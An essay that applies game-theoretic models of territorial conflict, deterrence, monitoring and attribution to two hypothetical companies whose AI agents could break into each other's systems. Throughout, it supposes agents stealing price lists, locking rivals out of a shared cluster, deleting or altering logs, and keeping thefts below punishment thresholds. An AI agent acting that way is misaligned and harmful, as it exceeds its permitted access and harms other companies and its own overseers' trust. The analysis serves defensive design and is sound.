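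Grossman first assumes that one war settles the dispute permanently, then considers a case where the winner controls the land for only one period, after which both sides have rearmed. A state that breaks its promise forfeits all future agreements, and the two fight in every period from the next one on. Let ρ be the weight that a state today gives to value one period later. Attacking an open border with no counterattack (γ = 0) gives the attacker the whole territory for one period, worth (1 − ρ)V, and then endless fighting, worth ρV/4 today. Keeping the promise gives the state half the territory, worth 0.5V. At ρ = 0.5, attacking is worth 0.625V, so the state attacks. At ρ = 0.8, attacking is worth only 0.4V, so the state keeps its promise.

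The border can stay open when ρ is at least 2/3. If a year's delay takes about a tenth off the value of something, a new war must be possible roughly every four years or more often. A higher ρ also reduces the fortification needed for a fortified peace. At φ = 0.3, where the table shows no settlement, a ρ of 0.5 would bring the necessary fortification down to about 0.03V each, even with no counterattack. Software agents could prepare a new attack within days, which would put ρ very close to 1. This favours an open border between them, provided that the victim can win back what it lost. Arden might regain control of machines after a lockout, but it can't recover the exclusive use of prices that Brook's agent has read.

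Fast change makes fortified borders harder to sustain, because the two sides must keep rebuilding them. Upkeep also gives each side a reason to attack, since a winner with no neighbour left no longer has to maintain the barrier. Grossman shows that a fortified peace is impossible if the present value of all future rebuilding, as a multiple of the first construction, exceeds φ/θ. If a year's delay again reduces a value by a tenth, even fortifications nearly as effective as attack (φ/θ close to 1) must last about eight years for such a peace to be possible. At φ/θ = 0.5, they must last about 17 years.

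The hardened test network stopped one generation of AI models but fell to the next, which suggests that a software barrier may last only months. If Arden had to rebuild its defences from scratch every six months, future rebuilding would cost about 18 times as much as the first construction, and the barrier would have to be at least 18 times as effective as attack. These figures are too high, because much of the old work survives. But a barrier that looks affordable when Arden first builds it may still be too expensive to maintain.

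The prize may also be hard to divide. Suppose half the cluster is worth only 0.4V, because the most valuable jobs need all the machines at once. At γ = 0.5, the expected payoff from attacking is 0.44V, which is more than 0.4V, so the open border in the table's first row fails. Fortifications wouldn't help at φ = 0.5, because they would leave each side only 0.13V. Once half the cluster is worth V/4 or less, no division is better for both sides than fighting. One company could instead take the whole cluster and pay the other. Grossman reports that scholars disagree about how often states can settle territorial disputes with such payments.

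Even a small inequality between the agents can matter. If two agents' attacks each face a counterattack with a γ/θ of 0.425, each agent needs 49% of the cluster to keep its promise, so an even split works. But if Arden faces a ratio of 0.6 and Brook a ratio of 0.25, which has the same average, Arden needs 39% and Brook 64%, so no division can satisfy both. If Brook faced 0.3 instead, it would need 59%, and the two could agree on a split of about 60 to 40 in Brook's favor. Brook, the more dangerous agent, would receive more simply because it would otherwise attack.

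Unequal wealth has less effect than unequal skill. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, describes a model by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which two sides divide their resources between production and fighting over what they jointly produce. As long as neither has more than three times the other's resources, both spend the same amount on fighting and end with equal incomes. The poorer side spends a larger fraction of its resources on fighting because it has less to gain from producing. By this measure, agents can be peers even if one agent's company is considerably richer.

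### How much the threshold depends on the formula

The value 0.414 comes from the contest-success function Grossman chose, in which the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' effective resources. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that it may depend on the difference instead. The choice matters most when one side is completely undefended. Under the ratio formula, that side loses to an attacker that spends any amount at all, whereas under the difference formula a small attack has little more than an even chance of success.

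Whether complete peace is possible can depend on the formula. Caruso reports that the two sides never reach it in the continuing-conflict model just described, which uses the ratio. He also describes a 1992 model by Stergios Skaperdas in which both sides can choose to have no weapons, but only if the formula gives an unarmed side some chance of winning.

The threshold also depends on how quickly extra spending loses its effect. In Grossman's model, an open border can survive an attacker that would win up to 71% of fights at equal spending. If each side's strength grew only with the square root of its spending, that limit would fall to 62%. Extra resources would do less, so both sides would spend less on the fight, and attacking would take fewer resources. The exact threshold is therefore only a rough guide for Arden and Brook. The more dependable result is that a more effective counterattack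 makes an attack less attractive under any of these formulas.

### The security dilemma

So far Arden and Brook have known each other's intentions and abilities. Without that knowledge, an agent that prepares to defend itself may frighten its neighbour. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) uses the term security dilemma for cases where the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so Germany could worry about the navy even if Britain intended neither.

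Means of punishment create the same problem. If Arden's agent collects ways into Brook's systems so that it can retaliate after a theft, it can also use them to steal. Brook's agent sees Arden's agent collecting them and has only Arden's word about what they are for. It may respond by collecting ways into Arden's systems, which then worries Arden.

Jervis says the seriousness of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. He combines these two factors into four situations.

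| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: even a state that wants only safety arms for attack | A dilemma remains, but both sides can often be safe enough |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an arming aggressor gives warning | Doubly stable |

He splits the advantage into two questions: how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar of attacking force, and whether it is better to strike first or wait with existing forces. Grossman's φ/θ relates to the first and γ/θ to the second.

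The second question shows how fragile an open border can be. At γ = 0.5, an agent that attacks expects 0.44V, and its victim expects only (1 − p)²V, or 0.11V. Arden's agent prefers peace, which is worth 0.5V, but it would rather attack first if it puts the chance that Brook's agent is about to attack above one in seven. Two agents that both want peace could therefore fight because each slightly suspects the other. If γ were 0.9, waiting would be much less dangerous, and Arden's agent would hold back until the chance of an imminent attack was about four in five.

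Jervis similarly argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Backups and spare accounts that Brook's agent can't reach would let Arden wait in the same way. They would also raise γ, because Arden could still respond after losing its main systems.

Telling attack from defence would help even more, but diplomats between the world wars spent much time trying to separate offensive from defensive weapons and failed. Jervis thinks some distinctions are still possible. A fortification can't move into a neighbour's territory, and Russia's broader railway gauge made it harder to supply an invading army, whether it was entering Russia or leaving it. Arden's access controls are similar, since they keep Brook's agent out without giving Arden a way into Brook's systems.

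Finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Arden's agent searches for flaws in common software in the same way whether it plans to repair them or exploit them, so an observer would have to see what it does with the results to tell which it intends. Jervis also expects an aggressor to give warning, because building offensive weapons takes time and is hard to hide. But an agent that already searches for flaws can switch to exploiting them with no visible preparation.

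Even a barrier can be threatening if it frees its owner from the fear of retaliation. Jervis gives the example of Egypt's air defences, which protected its attack on Israel in 1973. The effect is strongest with nuclear weapons, where both sides are safe because neither can protect its cities. A country that could protect its cities could attack without being destroyed in return, so city defences count as offensive here. If Arden relied on the threat of punishment to keep Brook out, it would have reason to worry if Brook became invulnerable.

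Missiles on submarines are the closest thing Jervis finds to a purely retaliatory weapon. They can destroy cities but are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side can have as many as it likes without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. The equivalent for Arden would be a punishment that can't also be used to steal, such as ending the arrangement to share lorry loads. That would impose a loss on Brook, and preparing to do it would give Arden no access to Brook's data.

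Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications and look for an outcome in which nobody puts resources into weapons and everyone's property is fully secure. This kind of peace avoids most of the dilemma. Grossman's later open border takes fewer resources, because it needs no fortifications either. But it relies on each side being able to mobilise for a counterattack, and a side that can do that can usually mobilise for an attack too. Fortifications can therefore be worth building for two agents that don't trust each other, even when both could in theory leave the border open.

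Protection may also be a poor choice when the attacker is weak. In Grossman and Kim's *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), a family with little wealth preys on a richer one. The richer family at first tolerates the losses because deterrence would cost more. As the predator becomes wealthier, the other family's property becomes less secure, until a later generation pays for enough fortification to stop the attacks. Wealth then grows more slowly than it did while the family tolerated the losses. An agent facing a peer is already close to the stage at which the family fortifies.

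Peace between equals may also involve some weapons. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models states that accumulate arms over several periods and choose in each period whether to attack. Two equal states may build up to the first level at which a sudden burst of arming would no longer give either enough of an advantage to justify attacking, and then stop. Arden and Brook might reach a similar balance, but they would have to spend resources on the tools, and one might misjudge how well armed the other is.

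### From land to software

Four of Grossman's assumptions are much less plausible for software agents than for states with a land border. He assumes that both sides know all the relevant quantities, that nobody attacks by surprise, that only two parties exist, and that the loser no longer has what the winner takes.

If Brook's agent underestimates Arden's strength, it may attack when it should not. Suppose γ is 0.5 but Brook's agent believes it is 0.3. It spends 0.18V on an attack that it expects to leave it with 0.59V. Arden's agent responds with its real strength, and Brook's expected payoff is 0.42V, less than the 0.5V it had before. Arden is left with 0.16V. States have made this kind of mistake. Jervis argues that European leaders before 1914 believed attack had a great advantage, although trenches and machine guns already favoured defence.

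AI agents have reasons to make it too. The value of γ may change with each new model, and outside evaluators disagree about how well the same model can break into a hardened target. Arden could demonstrate that it can counterattack, but a convincing demonstration might show Brook's agent which method to block. If the two agents run on the same model, each can estimate the other's skill by testing itself, though it won't know what tools or access the other has.

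Grossman rules out surprise attacks that break a settlement, so the defender always has time to respond. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. If Brook's agent has already seized the cluster and changed the passwords, a counterattack may be of little use. In that case, γ in the formula falls towards zero, and the border can stay open only if the two sides face the prospect of repeated fights. Surprise weakens fortifications less, because Arden has already built them when the attack begins.

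With only two parties, the defender also knows who attacked. If a third company could have done it, Arden may counterattack the wrong one or nobody, and an agent that expects to remain unidentified no longer risks its own share by attacking. Hidden and unattributed attacks therefore weaken deterrence, which keeps the border open in the model, but they don't weaken a fortification.

Copying has the most serious effect. When Brook's agent copies Arden's price list, Arden still has the list, and a failed attempt doesn't give Brook's prices to Arden. This is the earlier case in which a defeated attacker keeps its half, and no open border holds in that case at any γ. The cluster behaves like territory because two agents can't use the same hour of processor time. Data doesn't behave this way, so Arden may be able to leave the cluster open but still need a barrier around the price list.

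To leave the list unguarded, Arden would need to threaten Brook with a different loss in place of the forfeited territory. Suppose Brook also saves 50 a week by sharing lorry loads with Arden, and the stolen prices would be worth 300 to Brook before they went out of date. Suspending the sharing for six weeks would cancel Brook's gain, and a longer suspension would leave Brook worse off than if it had not stolen the prices. Arden could do this only if it learned of the theft and could trace it to Brook's agent.

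## What a threat of punishment needs: credibility and detection

Arden and Brook each save 50 a week from the load-sharing, so suspending it for six weeks would cost each of them 300. By the time Arden discovers the theft, Brook's agent has already read the prices, and no punishment will undo that. Arden can accept its loss, or punish Brook and lose another 300. If Brook's agent expects Arden to accept the loss, the threat doesn't deter it.

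A threat is credible if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came, or would be bound to.

### Why an equal may not carry out its threat

Courts and police mostly punish people who can't retaliate. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) say one reason to leave enforcement to the state is that catching violators and preventing reprisals may take force, which states usually don't want private parties to use.

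Arden has no state to protect it from reprisals. If Arden suspends the load-sharing, Brook's agent might lock Arden out of the computer cluster they rent together. Suppose Arden thinks there is a one in four chance of this and would lose 400 if it happened. Arden's expected loss from punishing then rises from 300 to 400.

Some threats are believable without special effort. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. Similarly, Brook's agent will believe that Arden's agent would throw an intruder out of its own data store. It has more reason to doubt that Arden would give up a profitable arrangement to punish the intruder weeks after it left.

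### Commitment and reputation

Schelling argues that a threat can work however much carrying it out would hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. Pedestrians stop lorries by stepping in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist carrying explosives walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up.

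A responsible government can't easily pass for a fanatic, so Schelling recommends removing one's own choice instead. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy must decide whether to start a clash with an opponent that can only fight. Arden could similarly write the suspension into the load-sharing software, so that a recorded breach stops load-sharing for six weeks. This commitment is credible only to the extent that Arden can't change the software afterwards. Schelling thinks deterrence usually fails because someone saw an option that the threatener had neglected to close off.

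Arden can also give itself more to lose by backing down. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) mentions staking national honour and prestige on carrying out a threat. Arden could similarly tell all its partners that it suspends anyone who breaks in. If it then let Brook off, the others might expect to be let off too. Suppose Arden loses 200 from each theft. If forgiving one theft led to two more, Arden would lose 400 by forgiving, compared with 300 by punishing.

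Political scientists disagree about how much past behaviour affects whether others believe a state's threats. Reputation may matter even less for an AI agent, because its operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight. Brook would then have to judge Arden's behaviour as a company, since the old agent's record might be a poor guide to the new one.

### Keeping the means to punish

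A violation can also destroy the victim's ability to respond. If Brook's agent deletes Arden's logs and takes over the account that controls load-sharing, Arden may be unable to suspend anything. In the first section's example with better detection, Brook's agent expected a punishment of 45 for a gain of 40. If one violation in five disabled Arden's ability to punish, the expected punishment would fall to 36, and the agent would go ahead.

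Arden therefore needs to keep its evidence and means of punishment, like its backups, out of the intruder's reach. It might copy its logs to a separate company and let an employee end the contract by telephone. Safe storage matters most for a powerful punishment. Schelling warns that a state with a great capacity for surprise attack may provoke its opponent into striking first, because the opponent fears losing its own weapons. If Arden stored the means to break into Brook's systems on a machine that Brook's agent could reach, the agent would have a reason to attack that machine even if it had no interest in the price list.

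### Violations too small to punish

Brook's agent can also keep each violation below the level at which Arden would respond. Suppose it copies the prices for one route a week, and each copy costs Arden 20. A suspension that costs Arden 300 is not worth it for a single copy, but over a year the copies cost Arden more than 1,000.

Strategists call this salami tactics, because the violator takes one thin slice at a time. In Schelling's example, which the website Athenarium quotes, a child told by a parent not to go in the water sits on the bank and dips its feet in, then stands up, and then begins to wade. No single movement seems to call for punishment. Athenarium also recounts his example of the Berlin Wall. The West had committed itself to Berlin, but it was unclear whether building a wall there called for a forceful response, and the Soviets probably expected a lenient interpretation.

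A clear threshold makes this harder. Schelling describes stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, so that an advance sets off the response. Arden could treat any unauthorised read of the price list as a breach, whatever its size. Arden can check whether a read took place more easily than whether it was "substantial", and Brook's agent can more easily know in advance where the line is. But a threshold at zero makes honest errors count as breaches. If a fault in Brook's software sends one badly formed request, Arden has to punish it or weaken its rule.

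Arden also needs punishments small enough to use on small violations. It loses only 10 by withholding the load-sharing for one working day, and it might well accept that to stop a weekly loss of 20. Keeping larger penalties for larger violations also gives an agent that has committed a small violation a reason not to commit a larger one, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, call marginal deterrence. If kidnapping carried the same penalty as murder, the law would give a kidnapper no reason to spare the victim. If Arden imposed its maximum penalty for opening a single file, an agent that had opened one might as well copy them all. Schelling makes the same argument about threats of all-out retaliation, which give an enemy that has decided to attack a strong reason to start with an all-out strike.

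### The danger of automatic retaliation

An automatic punishment is credible because nobody can lose their nerve. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling took such threats seriously but didn't want the United States to rely on them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this announcement made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion, perhaps one the Soviet leaders had not fully planned, would start a general nuclear war.

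An automatic response to a false alarm punishes a violation that never took place. Suppose Arden's monitoring system detects 90% of real intrusions and raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If Brook's agent breaks in on one day in 500, then in 1,000 days Arden will have about two real alarms and ten false ones, and about 85% of its automatic punishments will be mistaken. Successful deterrence makes each remaining alarm less believable. If the threat reduces break-ins to one day in 5,000, 98% of the punishments will be mistaken.

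If Brook also has an automatic rule, its agent would see Arden suspend the load-sharing for no apparent reason, classify the suspension as a breach of contract, and retaliate. If each company's system raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 87%.

Arden could limit automatic punishments to ones that are mild and easy to reverse. Schelling gives the example of tanks facing a crowd. A mildly electrified bumper protects them better than their guns do, because it works automatically and a threat to shoot is too extreme to be credible. Arden's software might cancel one of Brook's access keys at once but leave any suspension of the load-sharing to an employee who has looked at the evidence. The employee's review makes suspension somewhat less certain, but it prevents a faulty sensor from ending the whole arrangement.

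### Probability times severity

A threat's deterrent effect also depends on how often violators suffer the penalty. The economist Gary Becker formalized this in 1968, building on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. His expected punishment is the q·S of the first section. Polinsky and Shavell give the basic result for fines. If an act does harm h and the authorities catch the violator with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If the harm is 100 and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine should be 400.

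Becker argued that a state can save money by raising fines as high as possible and catching fewer people, because detection uses up resources while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Halving the probability of being caught and doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged, so the deterrent is just as strong, at least for people who don't mind the extra risk.

This is poor advice for peers. Suspending the load-sharing destroys value instead of transferring it to Arden, and doubling the length of the suspension doubles Arden's own loss, so a heavier punishment is less credible. Arden also can't take more from Brook than Brook gains from their dealings, unless Arden is prepared to attack. And mistakes do more harm when penalties are severe.

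Mistakes about guilt also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell explain that letting off a guilty party lowers the expected penalty for violating, while punishing an innocent party raises the expected penalty for obeying. If 20% of investigated violators escape the penalty and 10% of investigated innocent parties suffer it, the penalty's deterrent effect falls by 30%.

### How much detection repeated dealings need

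Arden and Brook deal with each other every week, so the main penalty for a violation may be the end of those dealings. Suppose each week is one round, and both agents normally keep out of each other's systems. An agent that breaks in once gains g. If either side concludes that the other has broken in, both permanently stop holding back, and each company loses L per round in broken deals and extra barriers, starting in the next round.

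The next round has weight δ. This is like ρ in Grossman's model, except that δ is also lower when the companies are more likely to stop dealing with each other for an unrelated reason. A violation triggers the breakdown with probability q. In a round with no violation, a false alarm triggers it with probability f. For simplicity, only Brook's agent could have broken into Arden's systems. The condition for restraint follows in four steps.

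1. If a violation or alarm triggers the breakdown now, the losses start next round and are worth B = δL / (1 − δ) today.
2. Even agents that behave will suffer a breakdown sooner or later, because of false alarms. Let C be the loss they expect from this. In each round the breakdown starts with probability f, and otherwise they face the same prospect one round later. So C = fB + (1 − f)δC, which gives C = fB / (1 − δ(1 − f)).
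3. A violation raises the chance of breakdown from f to q. A breakdown costs the violator B instead of δC, so the violation has an expected cost of (q − f)(B − δC).
4. Putting in the values of B and C, the agent holds back if g ≤ δ(q − f)L / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

An agent that gains nothing from one violation also gains nothing from a series of them, so this condition covers both cases.

Suppose g = 10, L = 5, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Without false alarms, the right side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 / 0.1 = 13.5. This is more than 10, so Brook's agent does not break in, even though seven violations in ten have no consequences. With a false alarm in one round in twenty, the right side is about 7.8, which is less than 10, so Brook's agent breaks in.

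| Chance of a false alarm per round (f) | Right side when q = 0.3 | Lowest q at which restraint holds | Average rounds before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 0.22 | never |
| 0.02 | 10.7 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 7.8 | 0.37 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 5 |

False alarms weaken restraint in two ways. They narrow the gap in risk between an agent that violates the boundary and one that respects it. They also shorten the time good relations would last without a violation, so a violator has less to lose. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of false alarms requires three more percentage points of detection. If f exceeds about 0.26, restraint fails even when Arden detects every violation.

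When there are false alarms, greater patience helps only up to a point, because the right side can never exceed (q − f)L / f. In the example, q must be more than three times f however patient the agents are, so even software agents that can repeat their dealings every few seconds need accurate alarms. If there were no false alarms, the right side would grow without limit as δ approached 1, and an agent that cared enough about the future would hold back no matter how rarely Arden caught it.

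The threat to end relations for good also has a credibility problem, because after a breakdown both companies lose 5 a round and could gain by starting again. If Brook's agent expects Arden to agree to restart, the threat deters it less.

### Temporary punishment

Suspending relations temporarily reduces the harm from mistaken punishment. *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter 1982, published in *Econometrica* in 1984) studies a cartel whose members have promised to limit their output. Members can't see how much the others sell, only the market price, which may fall because someone cheated or because demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

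If the punishment is long enough, no cartel member in the model cheats, so every price war starts because of weak demand. The members know this but must still carry out the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they excused a low price on the grounds that everyone had probably been honest.

The same change works in Arden's example. If the breakdown lasts T rounds, the right side becomes

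δ(q − f)(1 − δᵀ)L / (1 − δ + δf(1 − δᵀ))

Suppose Arden improves its detection to q = 0.5, with f still at 0.05. The right side is then 14 for a permanent breakdown and 10.2 for a breakdown of ten rounds, which are both enough, but 9.7 for nine rounds, which is too little. With ten rounds, the expected loss from false alarms falls from 15.5 to 11.3. The two companies would still spend about a third of their time in a breakdown, even if neither ever violated the other's boundary.

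A temporary breakdown deters less than a permanent one, so it also fails when q is 0.3 and f is 0.05. Arden would have to improve its monitoring before either threat could work. People may also be less forgiving than is optimal in the model. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the theory in the laboratory and found some support for it, but participants' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

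### Slow detection and silent losses

Even certain detection may come too late to deter theft. Suppose Arden will definitely discover the thefts, but Brook's agent can steal in every round until then. Three thefts are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 to the agent today, and a permanent breakdown starting in the fourth round would lose it 36.5, so it doesn't steal. If it can steal four times before the breakdown, its gain rises to 34.4 and its loss falls to 32.8, so stealing leaves it better off.

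When data is copied, the owner is especially likely to find out late, because nothing goes missing. Arden can learn of the theft only from its access logs, which Brook's agent may have altered, or from what Brook does with the prices.

Suppose Arden bids for ten contracts a week. On each contract, an honest Brook has a 10% chance of narrowly underbidding Arden, and a Brook that knows Arden's prices has a 40% chance. Arden ends restraint if it narrowly loses a set number of contracts in one week. With g, L and δ as before, whether the threat works depends on that number.

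| Narrow losses that trigger the breakdown | f | q | Right side | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 9.2 | fails |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 21.0 | holds |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 24.4 | holds |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 16.2 | holds |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.17 | 7.5 | fails |

If Arden accuses Brook of theft after two narrow losses, it will catch nearly every theft, but it will also accuse an honest Brook about one week in four. Waiting for six losses would almost eliminate false accusations, but Arden would miss five thefts in six. Arden could get better evidence by putting a few false prices into the list. If Brook's bids responded to a false price that existed nowhere else, honest competition would be an unlikely explanation.

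### What deters people

People respond more reliably to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In one, courts threatened people with a short jail term for not paying a fine, and many paid. In another, Californians facing at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than those of a comparable group. The other three, which covered harsher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, and the move from juvenile to adult courts, found no deterrent effect. Young men approaching adulthood did expect a 5.2-percentage-point greater risk of jail for car theft, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

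The evidence that policing deters crime is clearer. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud rose less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at high-crime places reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime. He limits this claim to apprehension because there is little evidence on whether the certainty of later stages, such as prison after conviction, also deters.

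These findings may not apply directly to peers, because most of the studies of severity looked at increases in sentences that were already long. Nagin reads the fine-payment study as a sign that lengthening a short sentence does deter. Peers can often impose only small penalties, so making those penalties more severe may still deter.

Much of the effect of policing also comes from officers whose presence discourages a crime before it starts. Nagin finds little evidence that faster responses or better investigations lead to more arrests. An officer outside a shop is partly a barrier, since a robber might expect the officer to stop the robbery. The Danish evidence suggests that visible guards do less against fraud, which is more like data theft than robbery is.

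Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a punishment's probability from the effect of its size. In Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, participants could take something from another person, and a third person decided whether to punish them. The probability of punishment they expected strongly influenced whether participants took it, but the size of the penalty did not. In an experiment by Sousa (2010), penalties failed to sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely.

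The speed of punishment also appears to matter. In Tyler's (2024) reading of the literature, certainty matters most, then speed, then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have studied far less. People would rather pay a fine later, but they may reasonably want to get an unpleasant punishment over with. Arden's stronger reason to act quickly is to stop Brook's agent from stealing again.

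### When people punish on faulty information

The experiments closest to Arden's situation let participants punish each other without an authority. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, varied how accurately participants could observe each other's contributions to a common fund. Participants were willing to punish even when their information was poor. When observations were inaccurate enough, groups that could punish ended up worse off than groups that couldn't.

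Their games were fairly short, and the losses might have disappeared in longer ones as people learned to cooperate. To test this, Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student received 20 tokens and either kept or contributed all of them. Each contribution gave every group member 10 tokens, so everyone earned 20 if nobody contributed and 30 if everybody did.

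In half the groups, the public record was always correct. In the other half, it showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time, and the students knew this. If all three members contributed, the chance of at least one false record was 27% in every round. Some groups had no way to punish. In others, a student could spend one token to take three from another member, up to what that member had earned in the round. In the groups with strong punishment, one token took away six, even if the total loss was more than the member had earned in the round.

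| Public record | Punishment | Average contribution | Average net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Correct | regular | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Correct | strong | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| 10% false records | none | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 10% false records | regular | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 10% false records | strong | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With false records, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left people with less than they would have had without it. Groups with false records spent more than twice as much on punishing as groups with correct records, and they kept doing so throughout the 50 rounds. Contributors who were punished tended to contribute less in the next round. Strong punishment kept contributions high, but its costs roughly equalled its benefits.

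The loss under regular punishment is less certain than it looks in the table. It was statistically significant in the paper's regressions, but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. False records lowered earnings more clearly, from 23.7 to 19.1.

The result for strong punishment probably overstates how well heavy penalties would work between peers. Students saw the other members' records in random order without names, so they could hardly take revenge on a particular person in a later round. Brook's agent would know who had suspended its load-sharing. Students could also impose a loss six times as large as what they paid to punish, whereas Arden would lose as much from a suspension as Brook would.

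Requiring agreement before anyone punishes may help. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting produced more cooperation and higher average earnings than individual punishment, even with imperfect information. Two agents can't form a majority, but if Arden and Brook shared lorry loads with several other companies, the group could vote on a suspension before any member acted on its own alarm.

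## How doubt about the culprit weakens deterrence

Until now, only Brook's agent could have broken into Arden's systems. Suppose a third company, Calder, also shares lorry loads with Arden and has an equally capable agent. Arden discovers that someone has copied its price list, but its logs don't show who. If Arden suspends the wrong company, it loses an honest partner and the thief goes unpunished.

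Doubt about the culprit lowers the punishment a thief can expect. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) argue that when a defender can't be sure who attacked, each possible attacker's behaviour also affects how well the defender can deter the others.

### One defender and several suspects

Their model has one defender and any number of possible attackers, and it runs in three steps.

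1. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to take it.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about a possible attack, such as which systems the intruder entered, which servers it used and how it wrote its code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

The defender wants to punish only the guilty. If Arden gains 25 by punishing the right company and loses 75 by punishing an innocent one, it acts only when it is more than 75% sure that it has the right one. The gain might come from stopping an attack under way or from building a reputation. Baliga and colleagues assume that this gain exists so that they can study doubt alone, setting aside the problem that punishing Brook may harm Arden more than it helps.

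The defender can make three kinds of error, and each has happened in practice.

- A false alarm is a perceived attack when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to enter its voter database. The intruders were testers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to imitate a Russian attack.
- A detection failure is a real attack that the defender misses. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm.
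- Misidentification is blaming the wrong party for a real attack. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, it discovered intrusions into its military networks that came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Why one attacker emboldens the rest

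After a break-in, Arden has to divide its suspicion between Brook and Calder. If both had the same opportunity and there are no false alarms, then

Calder's share = p₂π₂ / (p₁π₁ + p₂π₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which Brook's and Calder's agents attack when they get the chance, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that an attack by each would produce the signal Arden received. If the signal is uninformative, π₁ and π₂ are equal and cancel out, so only the attack rates matter. With rates of 0.2 for Brook and 0.1 for Calder, Calder's share is 0.1/0.3, or one third. If Brook doubles its rate to 0.4, Calder's share falls to 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, although Calder's own rate hasn't changed.

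Suppose a full suspension costs a partner 300, and Arden makes the length of each suspension proportional to how strongly it suspects the partner. Calder's expected punishment for a break-in then falls from 100 to 60. A theft worth 80 to Calder becomes profitable, so Calder's agent attacks more often. Arden then suspects Brook somewhat less, so Brook's agent also attacks a little more often.

Brook's extra attacks also get Calder suspended more often for things it didn't do. These suspensions don't deter Calder, because it can't avoid them by behaving well. Its agent considers only how much its own attack would add to its punishment.

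The effect has a limit. Suppose the value of each chance to break in varies evenly between 0 and 300 for both companies, and Arden detects every break-in. Each company bears half the suspicion, so it expects a punishment of 150 and takes half its chances to break in. Then the price list becomes twice as valuable to Brook, so Brook's gains range from 0 to 600.

| | Brook's attack rate | Calder's attack rate | Calder's share of suspicion |
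|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Brook's gains double, Arden's suspicions unchanged | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Brook's gains double, everyone adjusts | 0.72 | 0.56 | 44% |

The extra suspicion holds Brook back slightly, and the reduced suspicion encourages Calder. Baliga and colleagues prove that when the defender's evidence treats all attackers alike, the attack rates of strongly and weakly motivated attackers always end up closer together than their motives alone would suggest. They also prove that the model has only one equilibrium. In many models of crime waves, more crime overstretches the police, which leads to still more crime, so the same town could settle at a high or a low crime rate. Suspicion works differently because it depends on relative rates. If every suspect doubles its rate, each is still at least as suspect as before.

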